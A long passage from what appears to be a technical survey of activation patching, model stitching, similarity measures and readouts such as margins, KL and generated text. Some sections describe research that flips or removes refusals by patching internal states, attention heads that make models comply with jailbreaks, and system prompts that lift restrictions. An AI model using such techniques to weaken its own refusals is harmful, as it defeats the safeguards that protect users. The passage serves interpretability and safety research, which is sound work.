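To address this, they change the training inputs. For each training image, they make an artificial one by adjusting random noise over 200 steps until the donor's state at the joined layer is almost the same as for the real image. The receiver may still respond differently to the two images. They then train T on the artificial images, using the receiver's response to those images as the target, and test the joined network on real ones.

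If the two networks rely on the same patterns, the receiver responds to an artificial image much as it does to the real one, and T still works in the test. If the donor relies on coloured pixels and the receiver on shapes, the receiver's response to the artificial images is of little use for real images. In that case, agreement quickly dropped to chance, although ordinary stitching had indicated high similarity at the later layers. The remedy doesn't work for a map trained on the correct labels, because that loss doesn't include the receiver's response.

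This is a much better test of whether two networks use the same information, but it has limits. The experiments used only image classifiers, and there is no independent measure of true similarity to check the results against. When one vision transformer was joined to itself, output matching didn't find even the trivial solution of copying the state. Language models would also need a different way of making the artificial inputs, because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted gradually.

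An easier control is to replace the donor with an untrained network. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests this as a way to measure unwanted learning by the map. The joined network's performance with an untrained donor can't be due to anything the donor learned. But an untrained network still passes on some information about its input, so we shouldn't attribute all of that performance to the map.

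Smith and colleagues also joined a network to itself, using a classifier that had learned to ignore background colour. When they trained T on images where colour and digit matched, the joined network was more accurate than the original. If T had copied the hidden states exactly, accuracy would not have changed, so the gain must have come from T.

### Why similarity needs maps in both directions

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give a formal account of when two sets of states serve a task equally well. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the two networks' states and Y the correct answer. The states are functionally similar for that task if

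I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

The first term is the information about Y that Z₂ adds once we know Z₁, and the second is the reverse. If both are zero, neither state contains any information about the answer that the other lacks.

This definition counts all information, even if no realistic network could extract it. Usable information counts only what a chosen family of predictors can extract. If we fix the receiver's later layers and allow only affine maps, for example, the usable information in the receiver's state that the donor's state lacks is

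max(0, lowest loss of the joined network − the receiver's own loss)

where both losses are cross-entropies on the task. If the receiver's loss is 0.30 and the best joined network has 0.45, the gap is 0.15. If the joined network has 0.25, the gap is zero, the same as for an exact copy. The account therefore explains what a good stitch measures, but it doesn't meet Smith and colleagues' objection, since a map that exploits a correlation also closes the gap.

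A single map can't establish similarity because one state may contain everything in the other and more. Suppose Z₁ records which digit from 0 to 9 an image shows, and Z₂ records only whether the digit is odd or even. If all ten digits are equally common, the best predictor names the digit correctly 100% of the time from Z₁ but only 20% of the time from Z₂, because five digits remain possible.

| Task | Z₁ mapped into Z₂'s network | Z₂ mapped into Z₁'s network |
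|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | 20% against 20%, ratio 1 | 20% against 100%, ratio 0.2 |
| Odd or even | 100% against 100%, ratio 1 | 100% against 100%, ratio 1 |

Each cell compares the joined network with the receiver alone. The first column by itself would make the states look equivalent, so Almudévar and Ortega use the smaller of the two ratios as the score, which is 0.2 for naming the digit. Patching requires only the donor-to-receiver map, but the stronger claim that the two states are interchangeable also depends on the reverse map.

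The table also shows that similarity depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega prove that states that are similar for a detailed task are also similar for any coarser task derived from it. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the input, so two states that contain the same information about the input are similar for every task that the input determines. States that support the same task can still differ in everything that task does not require.

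One study compared 12,459 pairs of layers from image classifiers. As the variance explained by the best map approached 1, so did the probability that the joined network would keep over 95% of the receiver's accuracy. Many pairs with low variance explained also passed this threshold. The affine experiments, however, used one map trained to match states and another trained to classify images. High variance explained therefore predicts that some working map exists, but the result doesn't show that inserting the states produced by the state-matching map would work. The experiments included no transformers.

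### CKA and transfer between jet classifiers

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits*, compared CKA with stitching on two particle-physics networks that share the same six-block transformer design. The networks classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of collisions, by whether a top quark produced them. One network, ParT, receives every particle in the jet. The other receives only the splittings along the jet's main branch, which leaves out much of the jet. Background jets, those not from a top quark, average 43.3 particles but only 12.6 such splittings.

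Rai and Ganguly measured background rejection, the number of background jets for each one that the classifier wrongly accepts, at a threshold that accepts half of the real top jets. ParT scored 291 and the main-branch network scored 136. They joined the two networks with a linear map on a single vector that summarises the jet, and varied the number of donor blocks from one to five.

With more donor blocks, the CKA between the two networks' summary vectors rose from 0.76 to 0.93, but the performance of main-branch states in ParT's later layers changed only from 128 to 136. Rai and Ganguly conclude that similar geometry doesn't make states interchangeable.

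The flat line is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main-branch network reaches a rejection of only 136 on its own. The joined network was already close to that after one block, so a rise in similarity had almost no room to produce a rise in performance. When ParT's states were passed into the main-branch network instead, rejection rose from about 59 to 266 over the same depths. CKA is symmetric, so its values were the same in both directions even though performance rose steeply in only one. Most of that rise probably reflects the method, because ParT joined to itself also improved steeply, from 29% to 93% of its normal rejection. Compressing a jet into one vector evidently reduces performance less at later blocks.

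A better comparison comes from a third network, which received all of the jet's splittings:

| Donor's input | CKA with ParT, one block | CKA with ParT, five blocks | Rejection in ParT, one block | Rejection in ParT, five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main branch | 0.759 | 0.934 | 128 | 136 |
| All splittings | 0.747 | 0.960 | 134 | 242 |

After five blocks, the two donors' CKA values differed by only 0.026, but one donor's rejection was nearly twice the other's. Across all splittings, similarity and performance rose together, so CKA was of some use here, but a reader could easily have mistaken 0.93 for a good match.

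The deficit was also concentrated in a few unusual jets. Of the 100,661 background jets that ParT rejected, the joined network with one main-branch block wrongly accepted 557. CKA averages over all jets, and one or two principal components described most of the variation in either network's vectors, so a problem affecting about one jet in 200 could hardly show up in it. The AUC, a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks its inputs, is also averaged over all jets, and it stayed within 1% of ParT's.

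In *Grounding Functional Similarity*, calculating CKA on the artificial images revealed differences between networks that ordinary CKA had missed, but this variant could still disagree with stitching.

### Using similarity to choose where to join

Similarity can still help narrow down a large number of options. *KLAS* (Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) joins small and large image models to make networks that need an intermediate amount of compute. Three models from the Swin family can be joined in 1,152 ways, too many to train them all.

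They trained a linear probe after each block to predict the image's class, then compared the probes' probabilities rather than the raw states. Each possible join gets a score, with lower scores more promising. The score is the KL divergence between the probabilities at the donor's block and those at the receiver's, divided by the divergence between the receiver's own probes before and after its next block. They included the division because they expected a block that changes its input a lot to absorb more of a mismatch.

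They judged each selection method by the area under the curve of accuracy against computing cost, where higher is better:

| Method of choosing joins | Area |
|---|---|
| KL between probe outputs | 0.895 |
| Fixed rule based on model size and layer position | 0.835 |
| CKA | 0.812 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.802 |
| Direct matching | 0.764 |
| Mean squared error | 0.756 |

Most of the advantage over the fixed rule came from choosing which models to join. When both methods had to use the same Swin models, the KL score's lead shrank to 0.007 (0.842 against 0.835). Sanyal and colleagues also fine-tuned the joined networks for 50 epochs before measuring accuracy, so a good result shows that a join was easy to repair, but not that it worked before fine-tuning.

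They also tried the method on language models, joining the lower layers of Llama 3.2 1B to the upper layers of the 3B version. After fine-tuning, the networks selected by KL matched the reference answers on TruthfulQA, a question-answering test, slightly better than those selected by layer count. On one word-overlap score, KL selection gave 0.593 and layer count 0.576 for the smaller pair, and 0.645 and 0.631 for the larger. The gains are small, but the selection takes little compute. The probe-based score probably does better than CKA because it compares task predictions made from the states and ignores most of the states' other variation.

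### Autoencoders trained on the model's output

Sparse autoencoders raise the same choice of objective within a single model. They are usually trained to minimise the squared error between the real and reconstructed states, with a penalty or limit on the number of active features. In 2024, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end training. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this method as replacing the reconstruction error with the KL divergence between the model's output when the reconstruction is substituted for the real state and its original output. The reconstructed state passes through all the later layers before the loss is calculated, so errors count according to how they affect the output.

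An autoencoder trained this way can preserve the output while reconstructing the state badly. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) explains that several paths through the later layers can lead to the same output, and training on KL alone doesn't select the one the model normally takes. A low KL therefore doesn't rule out the problem Makelov and colleagues described, in which a patch restores the output through a path the model doesn't normally use.

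Its solution is to train on squared error first and then fine-tune briefly on both losses:

loss = MSE + α × KL, with α = MSE / KL

The method recalculates α for each batch, which keeps the two terms about the same size. A tiny constant added to the KL prevents division by zero. According to the paper, this brief fine-tuning improves performance slightly more than full end-to-end training does and uses less compute.

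The squared-error term is particularly useful if the reconstruction has to work in more than one model. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the margin didn't depend on the first coordinate, so an autoencoder trained on the margin alone could return (4, 1) instead of (10, 1) without increasing its loss. If another checkpoint's later layers also used the first coordinate, the same reconstruction would give the wrong margin there, even though it gave the correct margin in the model used for training.

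## Logits, generated text and reward as tests of recovery

Recovery depends on which output we use to measure the gap between receiver and donor, because a patch can close most of the gap in one output and little of it in another. For example, an autoencoder trained on a single margin can lose everything the margin doesn't depend on, and a test that uses only that margin would not detect the loss.

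### Six readouts

The table lists the common readouts, starting with those that involve the fewest steps after the patch.

| Readout | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | The logit of one answer minus that of another | Every other token in the vocabulary |
| KL divergence | The difference between two full sets of next-token probabilities | Whether the difference changes the answer |
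| Top-token agreement | How often two models rank the same token first | How close the other tokens were, and what follows a mismatch |
| Log-probability of a fixed answer | How likely the model finds a complete answer that the researcher supplies | Whether the model would start writing that answer |
| Generated text | What the model writes when it chooses each token itself | Shifts in probability too small to change the text |
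| Accuracy or reward | A score for the finished text | How the model arrived at that score |

The first three measures concern a single prediction, but they can still disagree. Suppose the patched model's logits are 5 for "Paris", 3 for "Rome" and 9 for "located". The margin is 2 in favour of "Paris", but the model would write "located". *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which studies vectors that change whether a model refuses a request, checked for this problem by repeating its analysis with a version of KL. The results were similar, so the margin isn't always a poor summary.

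KL covers the whole vocabulary, but a small KL can accompany a changed answer and a large one an unchanged answer. Here are two invented cases with only two possible answers:

| Donor's probabilities | Patched model's probabilities | KL | Same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.0008 | No |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.23 | Yes |

The KL in the second case is about 280 times as large, although only the first patch changes the answer.

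### When the worse circuit gets the better score

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such disagreements lead researchers to the wrong choice. They studied circuits, sets of components and connections that researchers propose to explain a behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by keeping its connections and replacing the signals on all the others, for example with activations from another prompt. The circuit's faithfulness score measures how close the output stays to the full model's.

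Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that the same automatic method had found. They scored each circuit by KL on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they counted how often its answers matched the full model's or, for one of the four tasks, how often they were correct. Depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL had the worse answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Across all methods, the rate was 18.0% for KL and only slightly lower for the margin (16.4%) and a difference in probabilities (17.6%).

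In these mistakes, the wrongly chosen circuit was worse by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, so most of the misranked pairs must have been nearly equal. When the researchers calculated KL with zeros in place of the removed signals, the rate of mistakes rose to between 38% and 44%, and for one method the wrongly chosen circuit was worse by almost 12 points on average. They still counted matching answers using activations from other prompts, so some of the increase may come from comparing a circuit's KL under one kind of replacement with its answers under another.

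The researchers attribute KL's wrong rankings to the replaced signals, which give the circuit's components inputs they would not normally receive. They tested this by restoring some of the full model's signals in 100 pairs that KL had ranked wrongly. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, including on prompts they had not used to choose the signals. Because they tried up to 50 combinations of signals per pair, the result shows that some combination usually corrects the ranking, but not that a typical one does.

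A circuit test disturbs far more of the model than a patch at one site, so these rates may not apply to ordinary patching. But if two constructed states have similar KL divergences, it would be unwise to choose between them without also checking the model's answers.

### Scoring a fixed answer

An answer often has several tokens, and the first may not identify it. If a model splits numbers into digits, 42 and 47 start with the same token. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, avoided this by scoring complete answers. For an answer with tokens a₁ to a_T, the score is

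S(a) = Σ log P(aₜ | chart, question, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

In teacher forcing, the researcher supplies the answer and the model assigns each token in it a probability given the correct tokens before it. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that this takes a single pass through the model, whereas in normal generation each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

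Niu and colleagues used pairs of bar charts that differed in the height of one bar. They measured the margin as the score of the original chart's value minus the score of the altered chart's value. Patching in the original states for the part of the image where the bar's height had changed recovered 78% of the gap in Qwen2.5-VL and 94% in InternVL3.5. Patching the unchanged part of the same bar recovered 33% and 49%. Both models had answered all of the examples correctly before patching.

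Teacher forcing can make a patched model look better than it is, because it supplies the correct earlier tokens. Suppose a patched model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.99 and 0.99. It ranks two of the three tokens first, which looks like partial success. If the model sampled its own tokens, it would choose a different first token 99% of the time and might never reach the other two. The summed log-probability, about −4.6, reveals the problem, but a margin between two complete answers could still hide it if the competing answer were even less likely.

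*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found this kind of inflation in methods that edit a model's weights to change its stored facts. Every method scored lower when the models generated their own answers than under teacher forcing, and the weaker methods' scores fell the most. The same could well happen with patches, though weight edits are permanent and may fail in other ways.

### From one token to a whole text

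Even very high agreement on single tokens leaves a lot of room for texts to differ. If a patched model and the donor rank the same token first 98% of the time, and we treat tokens as independent, the chance that 100 tokens all match is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The first mismatch would come after about 50 tokens on average. Even with 99.99% agreement per token, a 7,000-token solution would match completely only about half the time.

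Tokens aren't independent, so these figures are only a guide. If the mismatches all occur in one text out of ten and affect a fifth of its tokens, overall agreement is still 98%, but 90% of the texts match in full. Researchers therefore need to measure agreement on whole texts. If the models sample their tokens at random, the donor will not reproduce its own text exactly, so a fair comparison also needs the agreement between two runs of the donor.

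Matching text may also be the wrong goal. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can use different words but reach the same number and earn the same reward, while one wrong digit in an otherwise identical solution can lose all of it. Token agreement can therefore understate or overstate how well a patch works.

Results on fixed text can differ greatly from results in free generation. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models read the same text in thinking mode, where they reason at length before answering, and in non-thinking mode. The KL divergence between a model's predictions in the two modes was 17 to 20 nats at the first token (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms) but only 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token after that.

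When the models wrote their own responses, the modes behaved very differently. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 74% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in thinking mode and less than 20% in non-thinking mode. Its non-thinking responses averaged 2,700 tokens, while its thinking responses ran to 16,000 or more. The fixed text came from non-thinking responses, so the thinking mode was never tested on text it had generated itself. A tiny average KL on such text would be poor evidence that a patch had restored the donor's reasoning.

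### Patching once or at every token

Researchers can apply a patch once, before the model starts generating text, or repeat it at each token. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the set-up of Mehrafarin and colleagues, which replaces one hidden state at the end of the prompt, and the model then generates as usual.

Such a patch can affect the text by changing the first token's probabilities and by changing what later tokens receive when they attend to the patched position in the layers above the patch. A patch after the last layer can have only the first effect, because no attention layers follow it. It could make the first token's probabilities exactly right and still influence the rest of the text only through that token.

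Patching once tests whether a state can start a behaviour. If the behaviour fades later in the text, the receiver's own processing may have overridden the patch, even if the patched state was complete. Patching at every token tests whether the behaviour can continue with the donor's ongoing influence. Success is then weak evidence about any single state, because each new patch can correct the receiver.

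With repeated patching, the donor usually processes the text that the receiver generates, so that both have a state for the same token. The donor's states may therefore differ from those it would have had while generating its own text. Repeated patching is a harder test of constructed states, because each token brings a new reconstruction error and any wrong token stays in the input for the rest of the text.

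*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) adds a steering vector to only some of the generated tokens and uses separate classifiers to measure changes in toxicity and emotion. It compares several rules for choosing the tokens. The two best rules had their largest lead when the share of steered tokens was small, so the choice of tokens matters as well as their number.

### The first token of a refusal

In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) used both first-token and full-response readouts to study refusals in Qwen3.5-VL-27B, an open model with 64 layers. They compared prompts that worded the same message differently. From 108 sets of prompts, they selected 13 cases in which the model refused one wording but not another, and patched states from the refused prompt into the run on the accepted one.

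In one experiment, replacing the states at the last two positions of the prompt closed a median of 0.87 to 0.89 of the first-token logit gap at layers 51 to 60. At layer 52 the median was 0.88, and the first token changed to that of the refused prompt in 12 of the 13 cases. Replacing the states at the last layer necessarily closed the whole gap.

Xu and colleagues state that these results concern only the first token, so they do not show whether the model went on to refuse. In a separate experiment at layer 52, Xu and colleagues replaced the states at the last 21 positions and classified the full responses. Refusal returned in 12 of 13 cases. Because this patch covered many more positions, it does not confirm the first-token result, and it remains unknown whether the two-position patch would have restored refusal.

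The nearest evidence comes from patches in the opposite direction on seven other cases. Patching in states from the accepted prompt at only the final position stopped the refusal in four cases at layers 51 to 54 and in five at layer 55. Replacing the last 22 positions stopped it in all seven. Patching the final position was therefore often, but not always, enough to change the whole response. The first token is only a rough guide to whether a model refuses, because the model can open with an apology and then comply, or open neutrally and then refuse.

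The margin and the top token also ranked the two groups of cases differently. At layer 50, the two-position patch closed a median of 80% of the gap in the 13 main cases and 76% in 14 additional ones, but it changed the first token in only 9 of the 13 main cases, compared with 13 of the 14 additional ones. This is presumably because the additional cases needed a smaller shift to change the top token.

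### Patching during free generation

Zhu and colleagues provide one of the best tests of recovery in reward, because they patched models as they generated text and then graded the answers. They first used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, rewarding correct final answers. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 0.189 to 0.411. They suspected that much of this gain came from reactivating the model's existing thinking mode.

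To find directions that separate the two modes, they had the original model read the same responses in each mode. At every layer, they took the average difference between the modes' hidden states and the seven directions that captured most of the remaining variation in those differences. Let Q be the matrix with these eight directions as its columns, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The patch was

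h_receiver ← h_receiver + QQᵀ(h_donor − h_receiver)

The patch replaces the receiver's component along the eight directions and leaves the rest of its state unchanged. The researchers applied it at every position and at every layer but the last, while the receiver generated its response and the donor processed the same tokens. One control used the eight directions in which the model's ordinary states varied most, and another used eight random directions. The receiver generated two answers to each of 90 problems in each condition.

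| Directions patched | Trained model with original states | Share of gain removed | Original model with trained states | Share of gain transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.411 | | 0.189 | |
| Thinking directions | 0.244 | 75% | 0.300 | 50% |
| Highest-variance directions | 0.361 | 22% | 0.244 | 25% |
| Random directions | 0.417 | −3% | 0.211 | 10% |

The removal result is fairly convincing. The trained model gave 21 fewer correct answers out of 180 when the researchers patched the thinking directions than when they patched the highest-variance ones, and they had chosen this comparison in advance. The transfer result is weaker because the same two sets of directions differed by only 10 correct answers, which could easily be chance.

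Similarity scores depend mostly on the directions in which states vary most. In the highest-variance control, exchanging those directions removed less than a third as much of the gain as exchanging the thinking directions did. A reconstruction could therefore reproduce the high-variance directions, get a high similarity score, and still lose most of the behaviour that training had added.

The same patches also changed the length of the responses and the number of phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Applying the recovery formula to the reported averages gives different shares for each readout:

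| Readout | Share removed | Share transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% |
| Response length | 65% | 42% |
| Checking phrases per response | 80% | 32% |

All three show an effect in the same direction, but reporting only the checking phrases would make removal look more effective, and transfer much less effective, than the accuracy figures indicate.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can produce text resembling the trained model's without earning the same reward. The researchers added a multiple of the average thinking direction to the original model at layer 18 for every generated token. At half strength, the model used 12.4 checking phrases per response, about as many as the trained model, but its accuracy was only 0.29.

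### Multiple-choice margins and written answers

Many behaviours have no correct final answer to grade, so researchers often measure a preference between two options and assume that written answers will follow it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested this assumption for steering vectors. It took settings that worked on multiple-choice questions and scored the text that the models wrote with them:

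| Behaviour | Steered against it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended when steered in either direction. Steering towards refusal slightly reduced refusal, and steering in either direction increased hallucination. In 12 of 288 sets of responses, at least one response never ended, a failure that a multiple-choice test cannot reveal.

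An exploratory experiment on medical advice shows the same problem for patching. The researcher started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that others had fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The researcher used a multiple-choice test to choose 17 attention heads, then copied their outputs from the clean model into the fine-tuned one. A language model then judged the written answers to 36 new questions without being shown which model had produced them.

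The clean model gave 30 safe answers, the fine-tuned model 3 and the patched model 27, a recovery of 89%. Of the patched model's other nine answers, the judge rated eight borderline and one unsafe. The researcher also tried two changes to the fine-tuned model's prompt, a safety instruction and three examples of safe answers.

| Condition | Multiple-choice margin for the safe answer | Safe written answers out of 36 |
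|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 25.6 | 30 |
| Fine-tuned model, 17 heads patched | 14.2 | 27 |
| Fine-tuned model, safety instruction | 12.7 | 10 |
| Fine-tuned model, three safe examples | 11.7 | 23 |

The patch looked much less successful when measured by the margin than by the written answers. The safety instruction also ranked above the examples on the margin, although the examples led to more than twice as many safe answers.

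In the opposite direction, the margin exaggerated the effect. The researcher added the average difference between the two models' states to the clean model to see whether this would make its advice unsafe. The margin for the safe answer fell from 25.1 to −0.2, while a random vector of the same length left it at 19.9. With the difference added, the clean model still gave 9 safe answers to 15 questions, compared with 14 before and 12 with the random vector. Only two of its answers were unsafe, although the drop in the margin suggested that the bad behaviour had transferred almost completely.

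The exact numbers are weak evidence because each fine-tuned model came from a single training run and no doctor checked the answers. The patch also raised the margin on unrelated science questions by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for randomly chosen heads, so part of its effect may not have been specific to medicine. A similar repair of Llama 3.1 8B raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean version, but only after the researcher loosened one of the search settings.

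### Patching a reward model

A reward can also come from a reward model, a language model that developers fine-tune to score responses and then use to train other models. Most of the reward model is an ordinary transformer, but a single vector w replaces the unembedding matrix:

reward = w · h_final + b

Here h_final is the hidden state at the last token after the last layer, and b is a constant. Since h_final is the sum of every component's contribution, multiplying each contribution by w divides the reward exactly among the components. This method, called linear attribution, takes far less computation than patching each component.

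*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether linear attribution predicts the effect of a patch in two reward models. For a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, the study replaced a single component's activations on the preferred response with those from the rejected one. It did this separately for all 64 attention and multilayer-perceptron components in each model. The mean rank correlation between the size of a component's attribution and the size of its patching effect was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

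In Skywork's helpfulness example, the last three multilayer perceptrons had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first layer's multilayer perceptron had the largest effect, 30.31. Attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the final state, so it misses any influence through later layers, which is most of an early component's influence.

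Nadaf suggests that patching late components has little effect because parallel paths compensate for them. This can't explain the result for the last layer's multilayer perceptron, since no later component could compensate. Perhaps the perceptron adds a similar amount to the reward of both responses, so swapping its activations changes little.

The large effects in early layers may not show where the preference comes from either. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses on helpfulness was 6.4, so a change of 30.31 is nearly five times the gap a typical patch would need to close. The two responses contain different words, so swapping activations in the first layer probably disrupts how the model processes the text. The correlations are also rough estimates, because they rest on one pair of responses for each of three qualities (helpfulness, correctness and safety).

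Even so, the example shows why a reconstructed state needs to be tested in the running reward model. At a middle layer, a reconstruction could match the donor's state exactly along w but differ in directions that later layers convert into reward. Taking the reconstruction's dot product with w would miss that error, but inserting the reconstruction and running the remaining layers would reveal it.

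## Choosing the layer and position to patch

Patching in the donor's real hidden state can restore a behaviour at one layer and position but have no effect at another. A researcher therefore needs to find a site where the real state largely restores the behaviour before testing a constructed state there.

### Searching for a site

A site search patches in real states at many sites before anyone inserts a constructed one:

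1. Split the prompts into a selection set and a test set, keeping variants of the same prompt together.
2. List the candidate sites. A model with 32 layers, 20 positions and three components to patch (the whole hidden state, the attention update and the perceptron's update) has 1,920. Prompts of different lengths have no matching positions, so it helps to group positions by role, such as the instruction, the text, the question and the final token.
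3. Patch the receiver's own states back in. The output should stay the same.
4. Patch in the donor's states, and the receiver's into the donor, and plot recovery by layer and position.
5. Choose a site from the selection prompts, using a rule fixed in advance.
6. Measure recovery at that site on the test prompts. This is the true-state ceiling for later insertions.

Step 3 catches mistakes about which vector the software has stored. Jiang (2026) warns in *Refit the Probe* that, for Pythia models, the last hidden state in the standard library's output has already passed through the final normalisation. If we put it back after the last layer, the model would normalise it twice.

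The search has to cover layers and positions together, as Laubrock's experiments with negated statements show. The base version of OLMo 2 judged these statements poorly, with a d′ of 0.34 on 100 pairs, and supervised fine-tuning raised this to 3.09. Patching the fine-tuned model's states into the base model closed these shares of the gap:

| Layer | States of the statement | States after the statement |
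|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

By layer 20, patching the statement's hidden states had no effect, and patching the final position alone closed 89% of the gap. The useful difference between the checkpoints had moved from the statement to the words after it, and then to the final token. A researcher who searched only the final position would have had reason to think that little happened before layer 20, and one who searched only layer 16 would have missed most of the statement's role.

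The same kind of training produced a different pattern in Apertus. Patching the statement's states never closed more than 23% of the gap, while patching the states after the statement already closed 96% at layer 10. The layer and position that work in one model are therefore only a first guess for another.

### Why the highest recovery is a poor guide

After the last layer, the margin between answers A and B depends only on the hidden state at the final position:

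margin = (u_A − u_B) · norm(h)

The vectors u_A and u_B are the two answers' rows in the unembedding matrix, and norm is the final normalisation. If the donor and receiver share u_A, u_B and norm, patching in the donor's h makes the margin equal to the donor's, so recovery is 1 however the model reached its answer. A constructed state patched in at this site only has to give the right logits.

When one model reads two prompts, the input to the first layer is a second trivial site. Replacing the vectors of the differing tokens at that point is the same as changing the prompt, so recovery is again 1.

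With two checkpoints and one prompt, the states before the first layer are almost identical, so a patch there does very little. Recovery from patching all positions tends to rise with depth, because the donor's states include the effects of more trained layers. Laubrock checked both ends by stitching the checkpoints together. Taking only the token embeddings from the donor left d′ near the receiver's value, and taking every layer brought it near the donor's, with a difference of at most 0.05 in 15 of 16 cases. Choosing the layer with the highest recovery would therefore often select a top layer, where a patch is least informative.

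Noise also inflates the measured recovery of the best site, just as it inflates the highest correlation when researchers use correlation to pick a layer. If 100 sites all have a true recovery of 0.5 and independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best site will appear to have a recovery of about 0.75, but its expected recovery on new prompts is still 0.5.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* when they searched for attention heads that make models comply with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They chose the heads on one set of prompts and measured the effect of disabling them on another.

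For testing constructed states, I think a better rule is to patch at the earliest layer where recovery reaches most of its plateau, say 90%, in both directions. The ceiling is then high, and later layers still process the constructed state, so errors in it can affect the output. The layer may need to be chosen again for each checkpoint, since the best site can move during training.

### Four criteria that disagree

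Patching every site is expensive, so researchers often choose a site by some other measurement.

| Criterion | Site it selects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Largest state difference | Where the two runs' states are least alike | Whether the difference affects the output |
| Best decoding | Where a probe or the unembedding reads the answer most accurately | Whether the model uses that information |
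| Largest patching effect | Where the donor's state changes the output most | Which earlier computation produced the state |
| Best steering result | Where an added vector changes the behaviour most | Whether the model normally controls the behaviour there |

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, tested the first criterion against patching. They ran 17 models with and without a system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before a user's message, and computed the CKA between the two runs at each layer. They then replaced the activations of the five layers with the lowest CKA, and separately those of the five with the highest, with activations from the run without the prompt. On ten coding questions, they measured the fraction of output lines that looked like code. A model passed if patching the low-CKA layers shifted this fraction by over 0.01 more than patching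 the high-CKA layers did, and 16 of the 17 models passed.

CKA was somewhat useful for finding layers that matter, but the test was easy to pass. Replacing activations with very different ones disturbs a model more than replacing them with near-copies, whatever the activations encode, and the test counted shifts in either direction. A random disturbance of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

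CKA also didn't separate opposite instructions. Its profile across layers measures only how much each layer changed, and this profile was almost the same for prompts that imposed safety rules and prompts that lifted all restrictions (correlation 0.997).

Patching can also change a model's behaviour at positions where CKA is high. Laubrock compared base and post-trained states for the textbook summaries in three model families. CKA was between 0.97 and 0.999 at the text positions but fell as low as 0.44 at the answer position, so choosing the position with the largest difference would have excluded the text. In Apertus, however, patching the fine-tuned model's text states into the base model at layers 2 to 12 transferred 22% to 46% of the difference in d′. Laubrock cautions that CKA comes out too high when it compares only 238 texts in about 4,000 dimensions, so the text states may have been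 less similar than these values indicate.

Decoding and steering can work at layers separated by most of a model's depth. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. To get one, Nadaf averaged the hidden states at the last token of prompts with worked examples, then subtracted the average for prompts without them. The 12 tasks included giving antonyms, capital cities and past tenses, and the six models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

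Adding the function vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8. Nadaf looked for the right answer with the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to a hidden state from an earlier layer, and found it only at layers 28 to 32. A function vector seems to act more like an instruction than an answer, so it has to be added early enough for the later layers to carry it out. When Nadaf converted the vectors themselves into tokens, the results were incoherent, even for vectors that gave over 90% accuracy.

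In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens found almost no right answers at any layer. In five of those ten, a small trained network could decode the answer, so the information was present even though the logit lens missed it. The comparison also favours steering somewhat, since Nadaf reports the best accuracy over all layers and strengths of the vector. The logit lens was applied to ordinary runs, with no vector added, so the gap in depth compares two different runs. Still, a gap of 20 layers is too large to be explained by a noisy choice of layer, and someone who inserted a function vector where the answer is easiest to read would probably insert it at too late a layer.

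Jiang found a smaller gap in the same direction, using small sequence models on tasks with a known internal variable, such as the nesting depth of brackets. In every pretrained model tested, probe accuracy peaked several blocks after the block where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. In some models the probe was almost perfect at many layers, so the "best" layer depended on how the software broke ties.

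Deleting only one direction can make an important site look unimportant, because the information may survive elsewhere in the state. When Jiang trained a new probe after the deletion, it was as accurate as the old one (1.000 before and after in one model, 0.987 before and 0.988 after in another). Deleting directions until no linear probe could do better than chance removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy of two pretrained models, while deleting random directions removed less than 3%.

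A patching sweep is the most direct of the four criteria for predicting what a patch will do. The others take less compute and can shorten the list of sites, but they may exclude important ones.

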